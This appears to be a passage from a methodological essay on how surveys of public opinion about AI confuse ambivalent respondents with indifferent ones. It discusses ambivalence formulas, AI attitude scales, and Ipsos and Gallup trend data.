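No published AI survey appears to have asked people in its middle group why they were there. The closest ones, including Pew's in 2021 and 2025, asked people outside that group for their reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines responses to a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement that treats the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed, leaving 15% on neither side. The new survey focused on why people disagreed. A common reason was that AI isn't a threat yet but might become one, which could also have led to a middle answer on a different scale.

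A poll by Stevens Institute of Technology (2023), an American university, asked people for their strongest feeling about AI. It listed both "neutral" and "I have no feelings on AI", which separated two groups that other polls merge. Concern came first, at 25%, and 16% said they had no feelings, more than chose any emotion except concern. The 16% gives some indication of how many people are indifferent to AI, although it could include people who have never thought about AI.

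A follow-up question in a survey about AI could combine features of both experiments. The British version is quick to answer and easy to repeat, but it has no option for mixed feelings or indifference, which the Swedish categories include. When someone answers "equal amounts of harm and good", a pollster could ask which of these comes closest: AI does a lot of good and a lot of harm, it does little of either, the respondent has heard both sides and can't tell, or the respondent hasn't thought about it much. A random half of the group could explain in their own words instead, to check that the listed reasons cover what people would say unprompted.

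Gallup's sample is large enough to ask people why they chose the middle. About 1,700 people chose the balanced answer in 2026, which would give each reason a margin of error of at most about ±4 points, so Gallup could detect a change of five or six points from one year to the next. The question would probably take little time, since the lean question in Malhotra and colleagues' internet survey added only about eight seconds.

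## Surveys that measure hopes and fears separately

A follow-up question separates ambivalent people from indifferent ones after they have chosen the middle answer. Psychologists usually avoid needing one by asking separately how much good and how much bad a person sees in something, then looking at the two answers together.

Priester and Petty trace the single scale from negative to positive to Louis Thurstone's work in 1928, and they list critics of it from 1946 onwards. Someone who is torn and someone who has no feelings both score zero on this scale, which the psychologist Kalman Kaplan called the "ambivalence-indifference problem" in 1972. Kaplan proposed splitting the scale at its centre and asking about each half separately.

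Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna put questions of this kind to 198 Canadian students by telephone in *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency* (2002). The students rated how favourable their opinion of capital punishment was, from "not at all" to "extremely", considering only its favourable aspects and ignoring the unfavourable ones. A second question covered only the unfavourable aspects.

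### Turning two ratings into one score

Researchers often combine the two ratings into a single number. Kaplan added them and subtracted the gap between them, which always comes to twice the weaker rating. The stronger rating therefore has no effect on his score. Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin argued in 1995 that people are more ambivalent when their two ratings are more alike, and also when both are stronger. Their formula is:

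ambivalence = (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|

Here *P* is the positive rating and *N* is the negative one. The first part is their average. The second is the gap between them, and the vertical bars mean that only its size counts.

Suppose people rate the good and the harm they see in AI separately, each from 0 to 4, and their ambivalence score is the average of the two ratings minus the difference between them. The nurse who both values and dreads AI rates both at 4, so her score is (4 + 4)/2 − 0 = 4. The indifferent fisherman rates both at 1 and scores 1. Yet both could truthfully tell Gallup that AI does "equal amounts of harm and good".

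| Person | Good | Harm | Good minus harm | Kaplan's score | Thompson's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| The fisherman | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Someone with no feelings about AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An enthusiast with a small reservation | 4 | 1 | +3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| An enthusiast with serious worries | 4 | 2 | +2 | 4 | 1 |
| An enthusiast without worries | 4 | 0 | +4 | 0 | −2 |

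Thompson's score can mislead without the ratings behind it. The fisherman gets the same 1 as an enthusiast with serious worries, and someone with no feelings about AI ranks above an enthusiast without worries. Ng et al. (2022) print the formula without the absolute-value bars, which would give a person who sees great harm and no good a score of 6, higher than the nurse's. The range of scores they report, −2 to 7, fits only the version with the bars, so the omission looks like a printing error.

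When a study uses a single index of ambivalence, an apparent effect of ambivalence can come from the separate ratings of good and harm that make up the index, as Ullrich, Schermelleh-Engel and Böttcher (2008) warn in *The Moderator Effect That Wasn't There*. Among people who see at least as much harm as good, the gap is *N* − *P*, and the formula simplifies to (3*P* − *N*)/2. An extra point of good then raises the score by 1.5, while an extra point of harm lowers it by 0.5. If a study found that "ambivalent" critics of AI trust businesses more than other critics do, it might have shown only that people who see more good in AI trust businesses more.

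### Feeling torn

The formula measures how much a person's positive and negative views conflict, which psychologists call potential ambivalence. They measure felt ambivalence by asking people directly, for instance whether they have strong mixed emotions or feel torn between two sides.

How torn people feel correlates only weakly with the calculated score. Priester and Petty report a correlation of 0.40 from Thompson's own study, so the score accounted for 16% of the variation in how torn people felt. Kaplan's formula gave 0.32. Newby-Clark and colleagues found 0.39 for abortion and 0.18 for capital punishment. Ng et al. asked 136 students in Singapore about flu vaccination and found a correlation of 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

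Newby-Clark and colleagues think people feel torn mainly when both sides come to mind together. They timed the students' answers and found a stronger link between holding conflicting opinions and feeling torn among those who gave both opinions quickly and at about the same speed. On abortion, the link was 0.55 for these students and 0.19 for those whose opinions came more slowly or at different speeds. The nurse may think about tumours at work and about her son at home, so she may seldom feel the conflict. If a pollster asks about both in a row, she might notice it for the first time.

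Direct questions also make it hard to separate ambivalence from uncertainty. Ng et al. asked how "conflicted", "mixed" and "undecided" people felt, and the three answers were almost interchangeable, with an internal consistency of 0.945 out of a maximum of 1. The shop manager who can't tell whom to believe about AI would probably call himself undecided and get a high score, much like the nurse. Priester and Petty discuss a similar case, a person who has heard one good thing about something and suspects there are bad things still to hear. They report a colleague's objection that this is uncertainty, not ambivalence. Separate ratings of hopes and fears should distinguish the two better, because the nurse would rate both high and the shop manager would have little reason to.

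### Attitude scales for AI

Psychologists have built attitude scales for AI on the same principle. Schepman and Rodway (2023), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, tested one with 12 positive statements and 8 negative ones, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". In 2021, 304 British adults rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "neutral" in the middle. They were paid volunteers from an online platform, and more than half had a degree, so they don't represent the public.

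The positive half averaged 3.60 and the negative half 3.10. Schepman and Rodway reverse the scores on the negative half so that a high number always means a favourable view. Without the reversal, the negative half would average 6 − 3.10 = 2.90. On average, people mildly agreed with the praise and very slightly disagreed with the complaints.

Schepman and Rodway found that answers about hopes and fears correlated at only 0.40 when scored in the same direction. Correcting for random error in the answers would raise that to about 0.47, but the correlation would be almost perfect if hope and fear were opposite ends of one scale. They also found that a model with two separate attitudes fitted the answers much better than a model with one.

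With a correlation of 0.40, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 18 people in 100 are both more hopeful and more fearful than average. Another 18 are below average on both. A question like Gallup's would put many people from both groups in the middle, without distinguishing between them.

The split between the two halves has held up since. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, cut the questionnaire to ten statements and found the same two parts in a representative sample of 500 British adults from 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* describes a different scale, built from 96 candidate statements and the answers of 604 Americans. Its positive and negative halves also measured distinct attitudes rather than opposite ends of one.

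Even with positive and negative statements scored separately, each statement still has a "neutral" answer. Someone who chooses it for all 12 positive statements gets the same average positive score as someone who strongly agrees with six of them and strongly disagrees with the other six.

### Are the "indecisive" torn or unmoved?

Some researchers use these scales to sort people into groups with similar scores, a method called latent profile analysis. In June 2023, for *ADMIRATION, SKEPTICISM, INDECISIVENESS?*, Lau, Shum and colleagues surveyed 750 smartphone users in Hong Kong aged 45 or older. Their analysis split Schepman and Rodway's scale into three parts: positive views, negative views, and beliefs about how powerful AI is compared with humans.

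| Profile | Share | Positive | Powerful | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 18.4% | high | high | low |
| Scepticism | 12.3% | low | low | high |
| Indecisiveness | 69.3% | moderate | moderate | moderate |

Shum and Lau described similar profiles of enthusiasts, sceptics and indecisive people in a 2024 article. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) review this research and take the profiles as a sign that ambivalence is common, because many people are neither clear enthusiasts nor outright sceptics. But that is also true of indifferent people, so the profiles on their own don't show that ambivalence is common.

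Under the ambivalence formula, moderate ratings of 2 out of 4 on both the positive and the negative part give a score of 2, halfway between the nurse's 4 and the 0 of someone with no feelings. A group of torn people should score high on both parts, and this group didn't. Its members could have mild views on both sides, or they could have ticked "neutral" throughout. The group could also be a mixture of torn and indifferent people whose scores average out to moderate, although a profile analysis should pick up some of that difference if it is large.

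The researchers also ran focus groups about smartphones with similar people in Hong Kong, and AI seldom came up. The few who raised it did have mixed views: they admired its power to find information and worried about fraud. In the survey, the clearest sign of mixed feelings came from the admirers, who were more optimistic about technology in general than the indecisive group but also more insecure about it. Most of the 69% probably had mild feelings about AI or none, rather than mixed ones, though this evidence covers only older people in Hong Kong half a year after ChatGPT's release.

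Profiles can sometimes separate indifferent people from ambivalent ones. Yoganathan, Osburg and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Attitudes Toward Service Robots*, found four stable groups across five studies with a total sample of 89,541: positive ("adore"), negative ("abhor"), indifferent ("ignore") and ambivalent ("unsure"). The groups differed in how uncomfortable people felt after dealing with a robot and in how they rated the service.

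The labels given to respondents can mislead. "Unsure" suggests that someone lacks an answer, but an ambivalent person may be quite certain of both their hopes and their fears. *AI-related attitude segments in Hungary* reports on a survey of 415 people in autumn 2024, which used Schepman and Rodway's scale and produced positive, negative and "ambivalent" segments. The ambivalent segment was distinctive in valuing power, security and conformity, and shared an attachment to tradition with the negative segment. This is weak evidence that it was more than a midpoint between the other two, but only high scores on both halves of the scale would justify calling it ambivalent.

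Flanders and Nungsari also object to such groups because sorting people by their answers about AI is bound to produce groups that differ on AI. Using provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, they instead sorted people into eleven profiles by their broader values, leaving AI out, and then compared how the profiles judged AI's effect on humanity. The share with a favourable view ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across profiles, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same profile. Enthusiasm or scepticism about AI therefore doesn't correspond in any simple way to people's broader values.

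The strongest predictor of a favourable answer was optimism about science and technology in general. Some people with no particular view of AI may have given their general view of technology instead. Their number can't be determined from the survey, because respondents were asked for a single judgement between good and bad.

### How a critic can reach the middle

Separate ratings are most useful for interpreting trends. Someone who rates AI's good effects at 1 and its harm at 3 would tell Gallup that it does more harm than good, but she could later move to the balanced answer in several ways.

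| What changes | Good | Harm | Answer to Gallup's question | Thompson's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 3 | More harm than good | 0 |
| She discovers benefits and keeps her fears | 3 | 3 | Equal amounts | 3 |
| Her fears fade and nothing replaces them | 1 | 1 | Equal amounts | 1 |
| She sees somewhat more good and less harm | 2 | 2 | Equal amounts | 2 |

Gallup's totals would show the same shift each time. With separate ratings, a rise in both hope and fear points to growing ambivalence, and a fall in both points to growing indifference. If hope rises while fear falls, or the reverse, people are changing sides. The 114 people described earlier, whose positive and negative scores both fell, moved toward indifference.

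Equal changes in hope and fear may not show up on a single scale. If both rose by one point for everyone, the gap between them would stay the same, and so would everyone's answer. The steady share of people giving Pew's middle answer since 2023 is therefore compatible with feelings about AI growing stronger, growing weaker or not changing.

These rules apply to individuals, but most surveys publish only totals. If hope rises among half the public and fear rises among the other half, both totals go up, just as they would if everyone had become more ambivalent. In the first case, the public has become more divided, and possibly no one is ambivalent.

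### Benefits and nerves in the Ipsos survey

Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether they agree with a list of statements about products and services that use AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the average results. The 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April.

| Share who agree that AI products and services | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
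|---|---|---|---|---|
| have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| make them nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| make them excited | – | 54% | 53% | 53% |

The evidence for growing ambivalence is weaker than Stanford HAI's summary of the last year suggests, with optimism and anxiety rising together. The "more benefits than drawbacks" question asks people to weigh the two sides against each other, so it can't measure them separately. Excitement and nervousness are the better pair, but excitement didn't rise. Nervousness only returned to its 2023 level, so its rise depends on starting the comparison in 2024. The list of countries also changes between surveys, which could shift a global average by a point or so even if nobody's opinion changed.

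A single question with a middle option could have shown opinion moving in either direction between 2024 and 2025. People would have looked slightly more positive about AI in 2025 if asked to compare harm with good, as in Gallup's question, and slightly more negative if asked to compare excitement with worry, as in Pew's. Gallup's and Pew's own results diverged in much the same way in 2024.

The large change came earlier, between 2022 and 2023, when nervousness rose by 13 points and the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks still rose by two. People seem to have grown more afraid of AI without losing their good opinion of it. If an American changed in the same way, with her excitement staying at 2 and her concern rising from 2 to 3, Pew would have moved her from "equally concerned and excited" to "more concerned than excited". Such changes may account for some of the 14-point rise in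 concern that Pew measured over roughly the same period, but they can't account for all of it, because the share of Americans who were more excited than concerned also fell by five points.

India is the clearest candidate for growing ambivalence in the 2025 results. Nervousness there rose by 14 points in a year, more than in any other country, while excitement rose by two. A single scale would have shown only that Indians were becoming more negative about AI.

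These totals don't show how many people hold both views. In 2025, 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 52% were nervous. Those add up to 111%, so at least 11% must have agreed with both statements, and as many as 52% could have. If the answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 31%, compared with 28% by the same calculation for 2024. Ipsos could report the actual figure, as Pew did for its ratings of risks and benefits.

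### Generation Z grows angrier

Gallup, the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures ask young Americans about several emotions separately. For Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 answered online between 24 February and 4 March 2026. They said how far they agreed that AI makes them excited, hopeful, angry, anxious and curious. The question about curiosity was new. The margin of error is ±3.6 points, or about ±5 points for a change since 2025 if that year's survey was similarly precise.

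| Share who agree that AI makes them | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2025 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excited | 36% | 22% | 62% | 44% | 4% |
| hopeful | 27% | 18% | 49% | 38% | 2% |
| angry | 22% | 31% | about the same as 2026 | 18% | 59% |
| anxious | about the same as 2026 | 42% | about the same as 2026 | 28% | 60% |

For the group as a whole, excitement fell by 14 points, hope fell by nine and anger rose by nine. Feelings shifted from positive to negative, and the changes are too large to be sampling error. Zach Hrynowski, an education researcher at Gallup, thinks young people may be angry about AI's effect on entry-level jobs (quoted in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026).

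Among young people who use AI every day, excitement fell by 18 points, but Gallup found no significant change in anger or anxiety. They lost enthusiasm without turning against AI, so on average their feelings about it weakened. Daily users are 22% of the group, and that share barely changed. If their anger stayed exactly level, the nine-point rise in anger across the whole group must have come entirely from those who use AI less often or not at all, whose anger would have grown by nearly 12 points. By the same arithmetic, their excitement fell by about 13 points, so the shift from excitement to anger happened among them.

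In this age group, about six in ten of those who never use AI feel anxious about it, about six in ten feel angry, and almost none feel excited or hopeful. Indifference therefore doesn't explain why most of them avoid AI.

In the same survey, Gallup also asked employed respondents a single question with a balanced option, which lets us compare the two methods. They could answer that the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh its benefits, that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that the two are about equal. The share who said the risks were greater rose from 37% to 48%, and the share who said the benefits were greater fell from 20% to 15%. By subtraction, the balanced answer fell from about 43% to 37%. Average opinion on the latent scale dropped by 0.24 standard deviations.

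The single question shows the right direction of change, and its result also matches the rise in negative answers among adults under 30 in Gallup's yearly survey. But it would not distinguish a respondent who had merely stopped being excited from one who had become furious, since both could have moved from "about equal" to "risks outweigh".

Gallup writes that members of Generation Z express mixed emotions, because curiosity (49%) and anxiety (42%) are both common. Those shares add up to less than 100%, so the curious and the anxious could be entirely different people.

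### Problems with asking twice

Ipsos and Gallup both ask people whether they agree with a statement, and some people agree with almost anything. Someone who agrees out of habit both that AI makes him excited and that it makes him nervous looks ambivalent but may have no view. The experiment by Johns described earlier found signs of this habit. If one person in ten agreed with everything Ipsos asked, those people alone would account for nearly all of the 11% who must have agreed with both statements in 2025.

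A rise in careless agreement could also create a false trend in ambivalence, because it would push reported hope and fear up together. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Ipsos respondents who said they understood AI well rose from 67% to 68%, and the share who thought it had already changed their lives rose from 50% to 53%. These increases could reflect a sample slightly more inclined to agree or a public that was learning about AI. Careless agreement can't explain the Generation Z results, because excitement fell while anger rose.

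An agree-disagree format can also make hope and fear look more independent than they are. Some people agree with praise and complaints alike, which weakens the link between the two halves of a scale and may explain some of the separation between the halves of Schepman and Rodway's questionnaire. Kaplan's version is less exposed to this because "how favourable?" can't be answered with a yes, but it gives people the harder task of ignoring half of what they think.

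Gallup offers "neither agree nor disagree" for each emotion, so many of the young people who stopped agreeing that AI excites them may have chosen that answer rather than "disagree". The neutral answer is as hard to interpret for a single emotion as it is for opinion in general, partly because some people choose it when they don't know.

The order of the questions could also matter. A person who has just rated AI's benefits may rate its harms lower because the benefits are fresh in her mind, or higher because she feels she has been fair to AI and can now complain freely. Newby-Clark and colleagues found no effect of question order, but they varied only the order of the topics and whether the separate ratings came before or after the questions about feeling torn. They didn't test whether the good side or the bad side should come first. Ng et al. presented positive and negative items in random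 order, so the order didn't consistently favor one side.

A split-ballot experiment could measure the effect of question order. Suppose 50% rated the harms as high when that question came first, and 44% did so after rating the benefits. Asking about benefits first would then have lowered reported concern by six points, and some people with both strong hopes and strong fears would not have been counted as ambivalent. If a later survey switched to asking about benefits first, the drop could be mistaken for a decline in fear.
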